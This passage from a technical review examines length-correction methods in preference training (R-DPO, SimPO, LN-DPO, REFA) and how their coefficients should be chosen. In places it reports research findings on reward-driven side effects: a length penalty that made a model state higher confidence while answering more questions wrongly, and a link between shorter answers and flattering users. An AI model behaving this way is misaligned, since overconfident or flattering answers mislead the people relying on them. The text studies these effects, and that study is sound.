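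*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the somewhat newer Qwen 2.5 models and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems instead of length. SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at sizes up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, none of the 19 alternatives to DPO significantly outperformed it. (The "RDPO" among them is not Park and colleagues' method.) Li lists β = 0.1 and, for SimPO, γ = 0.5. If SimPO used that β, the winner's tokens would need to be about 150 times as probable as the loser's, on average, for the logit to reach zero. SimPO's poor results may therefore reflect these settings more than the division by length.

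Current training projects still run into the problem these methods address. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of training a language model for corporate use, plain DPO lengthened answers from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian version of Arena-Hard. The developers later added a length penalty to the reward for reinforcement learning. The penalty depends on the ratio of an answer's length to that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, so it allows longer answers to questions that need them.

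*Olmo 3* trained its chat model with length-normalized DPO and still added separate length control, apparently by filtering the preference pairs, in which the preferred answer was often the longer one. The length control made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores at that stage. But after later reinforcement learning, the model with length control performed better than the one without it.

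## What the length terms cost

The drop in *Olmo 3*'s benchmark scores was temporary, but length terms can also cause problems that an average score may not show. They can cut text that readers need, reverse a preference for length instead of removing it, reward a model for stopping early, or cause other unwanted behavior.

### Useful length

R-DPO uses the same α for a greeting as for a request for a proof. Suppose a model can answer a greeting in 10 tokens or 40, and judges pick the longer reply 57% of the time out of habit. It can answer a request for a proof with a 200-token sketch or an 800-token full proof, and judges pick the full proof 95% of the time because the sketch skips steps. With α = 0.01, the length term supplies the amount in the fourth column, and the model has to learn the rest.

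| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Labels' log-odds for the longer answer | Supplied by the length term | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 10 and 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Proof | 200 and 800 | 2.9 | 6.0 | −3.1 |

The correction is exactly right for the greeting. For the proof, a model that fits the votes perfectly favors the sketch, and training would also start by moving toward the sketch. Out of 100 votes on the two proofs, the 95 for the full proof each start with a gradient weight of about 0.0025, and the 5 for the sketch each start with a weight close to 1. Together, the 5 outweigh the 95 by about 20 to 1.

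Long answers are also more sensitive to small errors in α, because a slight tilt changes the average length by the tilt times the variance. Suppose greetings average 25 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, and proofs average 500 with a standard deviation of 200. At β = 0.1, an α that is 0.0001 too high produces a tilt of −0.001 per token, which shortens the greetings by 0.1 tokens (0.4%) and the proofs by 40 (8%). SimPO's length credit avoids this imbalance because it depends on the relative difference in length, which is the same for both prompts here, but it doesn't account for which prompt needs a long answer either.

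*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in separate reward models. It tests a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the correction reduced the mean absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction, and the same four had a stronger length correlation than before. When the corrected rewards were used to choose the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of the models.

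A fixed target length has the same problem. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a penalty that pulls answers toward a budget of 128, 256, 384 or 512 tokens. As they strengthened the penalty, the average length approached the budget, but the length-controlled win rate peaked at a moderate strength and then fell. For each of these budgets, some UltraFeedback prompts call for shorter answers and others for longer ones, so a strict budget lengthens some answers and shortens others.

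The best argument for a single α is that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the length term never compares a greeting with a proof. The model also starts from a reference model that already writes longer proofs than greetings, and it keeps most of that difference if the length term is weak. A length term that depends on the prompt, like the one in Bu and colleagues' reward model, could do better, but we can't tell from the labels which prompts deserve the extra length.

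### Inversion

A length term can also overshoot without making the answers look too short. The clearest evidence is Ferrara and colleagues' comparison on MultiPref. Two crowd workers and two experts, from a pool of 227 annotators, judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs of answers. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the ties and trained on each remaining vote separately. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 0.5B and a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ran for 1,000 steps with β = 0.1 and three random seeds. R-DPO used α = 0.005, while BA-DPO learned its length coefficient during training.

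They measured the average length of each model's answers to 300 held-out prompts, and also a held-out gap. The gap is the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting the label on pairs where one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, minus its accuracy on pairs with more similar lengths. A model that has learned to favor long answers can predict many labels in the first group from length alone, so its gap is positive. "Removed" in the table is the share of DPO's lengthening that a method undid.

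| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Removed, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Removed, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | – | 0.126 | 378 | – | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | 317 | 89% | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO, one shared coefficient | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | 344 | 50% | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean and personal deviations | 335 | 51% | 0.001 | 347 | 46% | 0.046 |
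| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | 383 | −7% | 0.061 |

R-DPO undid most of the lengthening, the best result by token count, though its answers were still slightly longer than the reference's. But its gap was negative at both model sizes, with 95% intervals of less than ±0.01, so it predicted the labels worst on the pairs that differ in length. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias. BA-DPO undid about half of the lengthening. It brought the gap close to zero at 0.5B but left a small positive gap at 8B.

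We can estimate the strength of the reversal from accuracy on pairs with a large length difference. The longer answer won about 73% of the votes on these pairs, so always picking it would be right about 73% of the time, and always picking the shorter answer about 27%. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5B model, DPO was right on 64.0% of such pairs, BA-DPO with one shared coefficient on 52.6%, and R-DPO on 46.9%. Assuming their choices were otherwise unrelated to the labels, these accuracies imply that DPO picked the longer answer about 80% of the time, BA-DPO 56% and R-DPO 43%. So R-DPO did reverse the length bias, but its preference for shorter answers was mild compared with DPO's preference for longer ones.

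A model's answer length may not reflect its length bias, because many other things affect how much it writes. If judges reward useful content and useful content takes more words, a model that learns from them should write more than its reference even if it has no bias toward length itself. Undoing all of DPO's lengthening would then go too far. SamPO showed the opposite mismatch at 0.5B, where its answers were longer than DPO's but its gap was smaller. At 8B, its answer lengths can't be distinguished from DPO's.

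The gap has weaknesses too. Zero is the right value only if an unbiased reader would find the two kinds of pair equally easy to judge. When the longer answer is much better, even a judge who ignores length will predict its win, which gives a positive gap. In the earlier runs, DPO, BA-DPO and R-DPO were each right on only about 52% of the pairs with similar lengths, so the 0.5B model had little ability to judge quality in the first place. Ferrara and colleagues defined the gap by the same 1.5 length ratio that BA-DPO uses in training, while R-DPO uses differences in token count. They also capped answers at 512 tokens, which probably hides some of DPO's lengthening.

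We also don't know whether the reversal made R-DPO's answers worse. At 8B, the reward model gave 6.7 to SamPO, 6.5 to DPO, 6.1 to both versions of BA-DPO and 5.7 to R-DPO. This ranking exactly matches the order of answer length, from longest to shortest, so R-DPO's low score may reflect the length of its answers rather than their quality.

The strongest defense of R-DPO is that α was slightly too high. DPO is R-DPO with α = 0, and linear interpolation between the gaps at 0 and 0.005 puts the zero crossing just below 0.004 for both models. A similar interpolation for length suggests that R-DPO would remove about 60% of the lengthening at that α, compared with half for BA-DPO. Nobody has tested these estimates. If someone chooses α to discourage length rather than to match an estimated bias, they want the model to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers.

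### Stopping early

SimPO's loss falls when the rejected answer's average log-probability falls. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model can achieve this by ending poor answers early, without learning what makes them poor. They observe that later tokens tend to be easier to predict, because the text so far narrows down what can follow. Cutting off the end of an answer therefore removes its most predictable tokens and lowers the average.

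Suppose the first 50 tokens of a loser have an average log-probability of −1.4 and the next 50 average −1.0, so the whole answer averages −1.2. If the winner averages −1.0 and β = 2.5, SimPO's logit before the margin is 0.5. Cutting the loser off after 50 tokens would lower its average to −1.4 and raise the logit to 1.0. The loss on the pair, again without the margin, would fall from 0.47 to 0.31, even though the loser's first 50 tokens are unchanged.

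Gupta and colleagues express this as a product of two derivatives. The loss falls as the loser's average uncertainty per token rises, and that uncertainty falls as the loser gets longer. Both derivatives are negative, so their product is positive, which means that shortening the loser lowers the loss.

However, that product describes the effect of replacing a loser with a shorter one. Training can't do this, because the answers come from a fixed dataset and only the model's probabilities change. Training might still favor shorter answers indirectly. The probabilities of all tokens at each position sum to 1, so when training makes the loser's next token less likely, other tokens become more likely, possibly including the token that ends the answer. But the loss also lowers the probability of the end token where the loser stops, which favors longer answers.

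Gupta and colleagues don't develop the part of the argument that concerns winners. For a winner, the signs reverse, so greater length lowers the loss. Since training moves the model toward its winners, the same reasoning could just as well imply longer answers. That fits Meng and colleagues' results, in which SimPO often produced longer answers than DPO.

The evidence for early stopping is indirect. On UltraFeedback, Gupta and colleagues show that uncertainty per token falls with length for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This supports their starting assumption. They note that it may fail for incoherent text, and some rejected answers are incoherent. They also show that SimPO tends to produce shorter answers than their own method, REFA.

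REFA adds a penalty on ending an answer before the longest answer to the same prompt would have ended:

λ · P(end at |y|) · (|y|_max − |y|).

Here P(end at |y|) is the model's probability of stopping where answer y stops, |y|_max is the length of the longest answer, and λ sets the strength. On Mistral 7B Base, raising λ made answers longer, and a moderate λ gave the best win rates. We would expect this if SimPO-style losses cut answers short, but also if these answers were too short for any other reason. A more direct test would compare the probability of stopping midway through poor answers before and after training, with and without division by length.

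REFA's benchmark results don't isolate the effect of its length terms. Its basic version had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8% on Mistral Base and 25.6% on Llama 3 Base, against 21.5% and 22.0% for SimPO, but REFA also learns from more than two answers per prompt. On Llama 3 Instruct, REFA scored 49.7% against SimPO's 44.7%, but REFA's labels came from a newer reward model. SimPO reached 53.7% when Meng and colleagues gave it better labels.

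The early-stopping argument also applies less directly to length-normalized DPO, which averages log-ratios between the trained model and its reference. Tokens near the end of a response are easier for both models to predict, so most of this trend cancels in the ratio. At the start of training the two models are identical, so it cancels completely.

#### Total reward and average reward

Huang and colleagues found a drawback to dividing by length in a different setting, DPO with a weight on each token. To get the weights, they ask the model which of the two answers is better and record how much attention the model gives each token when producing its one-word verdict. They scale the weights to add up to the answer's length, as the equal weights in plain DPO do. In one test they removed that scaling, which turns the weighted sum into a weighted average.

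| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Weighted sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |

The averaged version did clearly worse on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that it maximizes the average reward per token even when that lowers the answer's total reward. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.02 per token, for a total of 2.0. Adding a useful but less important explanation of 50 tokens at 0.01 each raises the total to 2.5 but lowers the average to about 0.017, so an objective based on averages favors leaving the explanation out.

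A change in the effective β probably doesn't explain the loss. The averaged version used a β of 2.0 instead of 0.005, but the training answers averaged about 360 tokens, so 2.0 corresponds to roughly 0.0056 in the summed version. The judges' preference for longer answers may explain part of the loss. The two AlpacaEval rates move in opposite directions, which suggests that the averaged version wrote shorter answers, and the Arena-Hard score isn't corrected for length.

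SimPO's results in the same paper are also mixed. On Llama 3 Instruct, it did slightly better than DPO on Arena-Hard, but its MT-Bench score of 6.51 was the lowest of all the methods and below the starting model's 6.78. Dividing by length seems to help on some benchmarks and hurt on others, but Huang and colleagues' test covers only one model with one kind of token weight.

### Pressure that moves to other features

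Before settling on α = 0.005, Ferrara and colleagues tried R-DPO on MultiPref with α = 0.02, a published value that is very strong for answers of this length. The 0.5B model's answers shrank to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the length of the untrained reference's, and the reward model scored them lower. On pairs with a large length difference, the implicit reward was right only 28.7% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would be right about 27% of the time, so the model probably preferred the shorter answer on nearly every pair, rather than two times in three as Ferrara and colleagues describe.

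The share of answers with markdown formatting rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under plain DPO. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting, but the figure comes from only one run. They also reweighted the answers to match the reference's lengths before computing the share, and with answers this short, the share may depend heavily on the few long ones.

At α = 0.005, there is little sign of such a shift. The markdown rate was 0.63, about the same as DPO's. On held-out pairs in which only one answer has markdown, R-DPO changed the formatting gap from 0.066 to −0.039 at 0.5B. If anything, the length term weakened the preference for markdown too, perhaps because formatted answers tend to be longer.

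#### Shorter and more confident

A length penalty can affect more serious things than formatting, such as whether an answer admits uncertainty. "It was probably 1889, though I'm not certain" takes more tokens than "It was 1889," so a per-token penalty favors the second answer, as does a reward model that scores confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing length might therefore encourage flattery as well.

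They tested such effects by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For every token, they subtracted λ/100 from the reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and they ran four seeds for each value. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest (λ = 8).

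| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the length penalty, answers became 17% shorter. The model got far more TriviaQA questions wrong, yet its stated confidence rose slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Flattery did not change significantly either. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the lower accuracy and higher confidence.

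It is less clear that pressure moved from length to confidence. Dropping hedges shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident, so the rise in confidence could come directly from the shortening. The lower accuracy could come from having less room to work out the answer. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because if brevity itself hurts accuracy, a penalty on confidence won't restore it.

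Lamparth and colleagues extend their theory to the implicit rewards of DPO-like methods in an appendix, but their training experiment used GRPO, not DPO. R-DPO might give similar results, because for the same reward it has the same ideal model as RLHF with a per-token penalty. But GRPO keeps sampling new answers and can find any that the reward model scores highly, while DPO learns only from contrasts in its dataset. The effect could therefore be weaker in R-DPO, and we need an experiment to find out.

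#### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for instance by measuring whether the corrected reward still correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can predict whether training will remove a bias, shift it to another feature, or overcorrect, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer.

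The outcome also depends on the answers the reference model writes. For a small tilt, the average of any feature changes by the tilt times the covariance of that feature with length among those answers. For example, two reference models might both have answer lengths with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. In the first, confidence is unrelated to length. In the second, shorter answers are more confident, with a covariance of −10 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. A tilt of −0.002 per token shortens both models' answers by about 20 tokens, but it raises stated confidence by 0.02 only in the second. A test set of other models' answers would give the same score in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar approach in their proof, where they keep the test set and rewards the same, vary only the reference model, and get four different outcomes.

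Their second theorem is that two further measurements are enough. One is how the quality of the model's own answers changes when we add the correction, and the other is how much other unwanted features of those answers change. These give six cases:

| Quality of the model's answers | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | The correction worked | It worked, but with a side effect |
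| Stays the same | No real effect | The bias moved |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | The bias moved and did harm |

This theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the two measurements it uses to identify the case also define the cases. The hard part is measuring quality without a judge biased toward length, and listing the features that matter. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can rule out a shift only in the features that have been measured.

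Their practical advice is to generate answers with the corrected reward, either by picking the best of several or through a short round of training, using at least two reference models from different families. Researchers should then report at least accuracy and changes in length, confidence and flattery. They should also report how much the correction changed the reward's scale, since rescaling a reward preserves its rankings but changes how far training moves the model.

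Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone. Five, including R-DPO, lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of the five this emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but their papers don't report enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 papers don't measure how the quality of the trained model's answers changed, and none of the 30 measures confidence on those answers.

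The same criticism applies to part of the MultiPref comparison. The held-out gap comes from a fixed set of answers, so BA-DPO's small gap alone can't show that the length bias didn't turn into another bias. Ferrara and colleagues did check for markdown in answers generated by models trained with R-DPO and SamPO to correct length. For BA-DPO, they report the markdown rate only for models trained to correct formatting, so we don't know whether correcting length changed it.

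## How sensitive the result is to the coefficient

On MultiPref, R-DPO at α = 0.02 cut the 0.5B model's answers to less than half the reference's length, while α = 0.005 left them about as long as the reference's. Other papers use much larger values without answers shrinking this much. To compare coefficients across papers, we have to account for answer length, β and the amount of training.

### Log-odds per token

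α is measured in log-odds per token, so the same value is weak on short answers and strong on long ones. The table gives the log-odds that the length expert assigns to the longer answer, with the matching probability in parentheses.

| α | 20 tokens longer | 100 tokens longer | 300 tokens longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 (52%) | 0.5 (62%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| 0.02 | 0.4 (60%) | 2 (88%) | 6 (99.8%) |
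| 0.05 | 1 (73%) | 5 (99.3%) | 15 (nearly 100%) |
| 0.5 | 10 (99.995%) | 50 (nearly 100%) | 150 (nearly 100%) |

At α = 0.5, a length difference of only 20 tokens contributes 10 log-odds. At the start of training, the gradient weight is then about 0.00005 for a pair with the longer winner and almost exactly 1 for a pair with the shorter winner, so it takes 22,000 pairs with the longer winner to balance one with the shorter. The model learns almost nothing from a long winner, however good it is. It still learns from pairs with short winners or with two answers of nearly equal length.

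Once the weights are this close to 0 and 1, raising α further changes where training would end but hardly changes the early updates. If the labels favor neither length, the updates balance when the model's own logit for the longer answer is −10 at α = 0.5 and −20 at α = 1.0. Two runs at these values could therefore produce similar models only if both are short.

### The values that Park and colleagues used

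Park and colleagues used α = 0.005 and 0.01 in their main dialogue experiments and 0.1 in the two-epoch dialogue run. For the Reddit summaries, they report α = 0.05 when comparing answer lengths, but 0.2 and 0.5 when comparing win rates. Their appendix plots implicit rewards for the Reddit summaries at 0.02 and 0.05.

The summary values of 0.2 and 0.5 probably have misplaced decimal points and should be 0.02 and 0.05. Summary lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so a difference of that size contributes 0.7 at α = 0.05. Dialogue lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, which also contributes about 0.7 at α = 0.01. With the corrected values, the penalty is therefore about equally strong in both experiments. At α = 0.5, a typical difference between summaries would contribute 7, and most pairs with a longer winner would have almost no effect on training, yet the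 reported win rate fell only slightly.

This probably also explains the "published" 0.02 that Ferrara and colleagues tried on MultiPref. The R-DPO paper gives this value only in its appendix, for summaries that average under 40 tokens. The iterative version of R-DPO also used 0.02, with labels from a reward model that strongly favored long answers. MultiPref has neither such short responses nor such a strong length preference in its labels. For a pair of 240 and 360 tokens, α = 0.02 adds 2.4 log-odds for the longer answer, while the labels favor such answers by about 0.9.

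### Similar coefficients, different results

The next table compares each of five R-DPO runs, all with β = 0.1, with plain DPO in the same setup. Lengths are in tokens. The prompts differ between papers, so only the percentages are comparable.

| Source | Model and data | α | Length, DPO | Length, R-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | 0.005 | 385 | 311 | −19% |
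| Lu and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 372 | 250 | −33% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | 0.02 | 385 | 138 | −64% |
| Park and colleagues | Phi-2 2.7B, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 276 | 269 | −2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 393 | 318 | −19% |

The largest α had the smallest effect in one case, and in another it had the same effect as a value ten times smaller. On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, α = 0.05 raised the MT-Bench score only from 6.48 to 6.50. According to the formula for a perfect fit, that α should have made the answers collapse.

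The amount of training probably explains part of this. α sets the target, but the learning rate and the number of steps determine how close the model gets to it. Phi-2 was trained for one epoch, and even plain DPO lengthened its answers by only 24 tokens. Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs. The models and labels also differ, so we can't separate the causes from these five runs.

Meng and colleagues searched α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for R-DPO. Every α in the table that shortened answers by more than a fifth is below 0.05, the smallest value they searched. On UltraFeedback, where answers average about 250 tokens, a length difference of 100 tokens shifts the log-odds by 5 to 100, depending on α. They therefore tested no mild correction, and R-DPO might have done better in their comparison with α = 0.005 or 0.01.

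R-DPO had more chances than DPO to score well by luck, since with four learning rates its grid allows up to 48 combinations and DPO's allows up to 12. If all the runs were equally good and their measured win rates varied independently by about one point, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 points on average. This matches R-DPO's average lead over DPO in Meng and colleagues' five settings. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, since all the runs answered the same 805 prompts, but a lead of this size is weak evidence that the length term helps.

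### Why a value does not carry over to another β

A fully trained R-DPO model has a tilt toward length of (s − α)/β per token, where s is the per-token preference for length in the labels. The length term contributes −α/β to this tilt, so α/β describes the term's strength better than α alone. This ratio ranges from 0.01 to 0.2 in Park and colleagues' main dialogue experiments and from 0.5 to 100 in Meng and colleagues' grid.

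It may seem that we could keep α/β constant when β changes, but this fails as well, because the labels' contribution is s/β and it also changes. If τ is the tilt we want, the formula gives

α = s − βτ.

Suppose s = 0.006, and a run with β = 0.1 and α = 0.01 produces answers of the right length. Its tilt is −0.04 per token. The table shows three ways to choose α for a new run with β = 0.01.

| Choice for the new run | α | Tilt per token |
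|---|---|---|
| Keep α | 0.01 | −0.4 |
| Keep α/β | 0.001 | +0.5 |
| Use α = s − βτ | 0.0064 | −0.04 |

Keeping α makes the preference for short answers ten times stronger, and keeping the ratio turns it into a strong preference for long ones. The right α is close to s, because at a small β any difference between them has a large effect. The formula requires an estimate of s, which a search over α alone does not provide.

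Even without a length term, it is hard to reuse one model's β for another. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies β and the learning rate together for each model to study how the best settings change with model size and when not to transfer them. R-DPO adds a third setting to tune, the length coefficient.

### Tuning SimPO

SimPO has no α, but it has β and the target margin γ. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own best settings often fall outside these ranges:

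| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Required ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, better labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The last column gives the ratio of the winner's typical token probability to the loser's at which the logit is zero. This depends only on γ/β, so the last row is less extreme than its individual β and γ values. Still, γ/β varies almost sevenfold, with the two Mistral models at opposite ends.

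Meng and colleagues also varied γ on Mistral Base. As γ rose, SimPO's reward ranked the labeled winner higher on more of the held-out pairs, but the length-controlled win rate rose and then fell. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing γ. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the winners, which they warn can eventually degrade the text. Removing the margin (γ = 0) lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral Base but only 1.2 on Mistral Instruct, where the best γ was already small.

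The learning rate can matter more than either coefficient. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, increasing it from 4e-7 to 1e-6 raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 57.4%. On Gemma 2 9B, three learning rates between 6e-7 and 1e-6 gave win rates within 1.4 points of each other and nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K.

Other groups have had mixed results with SimPO's settings. Lu and colleagues found that it collapsed with β = 0.1 and three epochs, the settings they used for other methods. If they kept γ at 0.3, the winner's tokens would have had to be about 20 times as probable as the loser's for the logit to reach zero, so training would have kept widening the gap long after the model ranked the pair correctly. After they switched to β = 2.5 and one epoch, SimPO still reached a length-controlled win rate of only 7.8% on Tulu 2, about half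 of DPO's. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the best γ ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 across three models, so a user who copies one published γ could easily be off by a factor of three or four.

### How robust is length-normalized DPO?

Most comparisons report each method's best run. Ahrabian and colleagues, who introduced the name LN-DPO in the Findings of NAACL 2025, instead examined what a user can expect from a limited hyperparameter search. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from a different dataset, Anthropic's dialogues. A separate reward model scored the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens.

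The hyperparameter search covered five values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5, and six for LN-DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5. For SimPO, it combined four values of β with six of γ. It also varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, which was either one or three. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours.

The best runs of the three methods scored almost the same. The table gives DPO's results and the relative change for the other two.

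| Measure, best run | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

The methods differed more away from their best settings. Across the whole grid, LN-DPO and SimPO scored higher on average than DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile and found that DPO's performance had dropped sharply, while that of the other two had not. DPO beat SimPO head-to-head 47.5% of the time when both used their best settings and 44.3% of the time at the 75th percentile. That drop matters to someone who can do only a few runs, but it is only about three points.

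Ahrabian and colleagues report that LN-DPO's advantage in producing shorter answers was less consistent, shrinking as they included weaker settings. Even among the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO. So dividing by length shortened answers reliably only with well-chosen settings.

The stability result also depends on how wide the grids were. DPO's largest β was 50 times its smallest, while LN-DPO's was 3.5 times its smallest. For answers of 100 tokens, about the length that the best LN-DPO run produced, LN-DPO's range corresponds to a plain β of 0.01 to 0.035. DPO's grid went up to 0.5, where the model can hardly move from its starting point, and many of the DPO runs failed to improve on it. Ahrabian and colleagues reasonably widened each range until results leveled off or became erratic, but a comparison over equivalent ranges would be more convincing.

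A plausible reason for the stability is that dividing by length prevents a few long answers from dominating the loss. Without this division, the variance of the summed log-ratio grows with the length of the answer, so one β can be too large for long answers and too small for short ones.

The study compares LN-DPO's stability with DPO's, not SimPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest trying SimPO first, with β from 1.0 to 1.5 and γ around 1.2, and LN-DPO second. They prefer LN-DPO where drifting from the starting model would be risky, because SimPO has no reference model to limit the drift. They tested one model and one training dataset and did not include R-DPO, so their results don't cover α.

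### Does dividing by length remove the problem?

LN-DPO has one setting fewer than R-DPO, but the remaining one still matters. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, with the learning rate at 0.0000005 and three epochs, the average benchmark score depended strongly on β:

| β | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 |

The model scored 55.7 before this training, so the largest β only prevented a drop in the score. *Tulu 3* reached 57.3 with β = 5 by training for one epoch instead of three, and 56.1 by lowering the learning rate to a fifth of its original value. A larger β, fewer steps and a lower learning rate all keep the model closer to its starting point, so β can't be tuned separately from the other two.

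The usual β = 5 isn't universal either. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses it for seven models but uses 0.5 for the eighth, OLMo 2 1B, whose released version used 5. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a regularization term with its own strength, λ, to LN-DPO. This raised length-controlled win rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three models, but λ also has to be tuned.

Dividing by length solves the problem of units, because doubling the length of both answers doubles R-DPO's length term but leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged. But it doesn't let the user decide how strongly to correct for length. LN-DPO's effective length coefficient changes as the model trains, so the strength of the correction depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps. If the answers come out too long, an R-DPO user can raise α, while an LN-DPO user has to change β, which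 affects everything else the model learns.

So choosing the coefficient becomes less of a problem, but much of the difficulty shifts to choosing β. That may work well for someone who only wants a sensible default, but it works less well for someone who needs answers of a particular length.

### Choosing α

The length bias in the preference labels, s, is a better starting point than a published α. We can estimate s as the slope of a logistic regression that predicts which answer won from the difference in token count. The slope has the same units as α.

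We can estimate s roughly from summary statistics, without the individual pairs. When s is small, the average length gap between winners and losers is about s times the variance of answer lengths for one prompt. Park and colleagues report only the variance over all prompts, which is larger, so dividing the gap by it gives a lower bound on s. This bound is 3.9 / 74², or about 0.0007, for their dialogues and 2.7 / 14², or about 0.014, for their summaries. The bound for summaries is close to the 0.02 in their appendix and far below 0.2 or 0.5.

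Ferrara and colleagues give enough detail on MultiPref to show how s changes with the length difference. The table assumes that the two answers in a pair average 300 tokens, roughly the length of the reference models' answers, and uses one typical ratio from each group.

| Longer answer's length relative to the shorter | Labels' log-odds for the longer answer | Approximate difference in tokens | Log-odds per token |
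|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.6 | 100 | 0.006 |
| 1.75 times | 0.9 | 165 | 0.005 |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 | 255 | 0.004 |
| 4 times | 1.05 | 360 | 0.003 |

So s is between 0.003 and 0.006, and α = 0.02 was three to seven times too strong. The interpolated α at which the held-out gap reaches zero is just below 0.004, which is inside this range. Both estimates are rough, but one comes from the labels alone and the other from trained models.

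The estimate is best treated as an upper limit because it counts even deserved wins by longer answers as bias. How far below it to start is a judgment call. As one reference point, BA-DPO's learned length coefficients for the Qwen and Llama models were about 70 to 82% of the estimate from the labels. The same percentages would give an α of roughly 0.003 for MultiPref.

The next step is to train at α = 0, at the starting value, and at one or more values on each side of the starting value, keeping β, the learning rate and the number of steps the same. Average length alone isn't enough to identify the best run, as the reversed preference at α = 0.005 on MultiPref showed. A clearly negative held-out gap suggests that α is too high, unless the designer wants to penalize length for its own sake.

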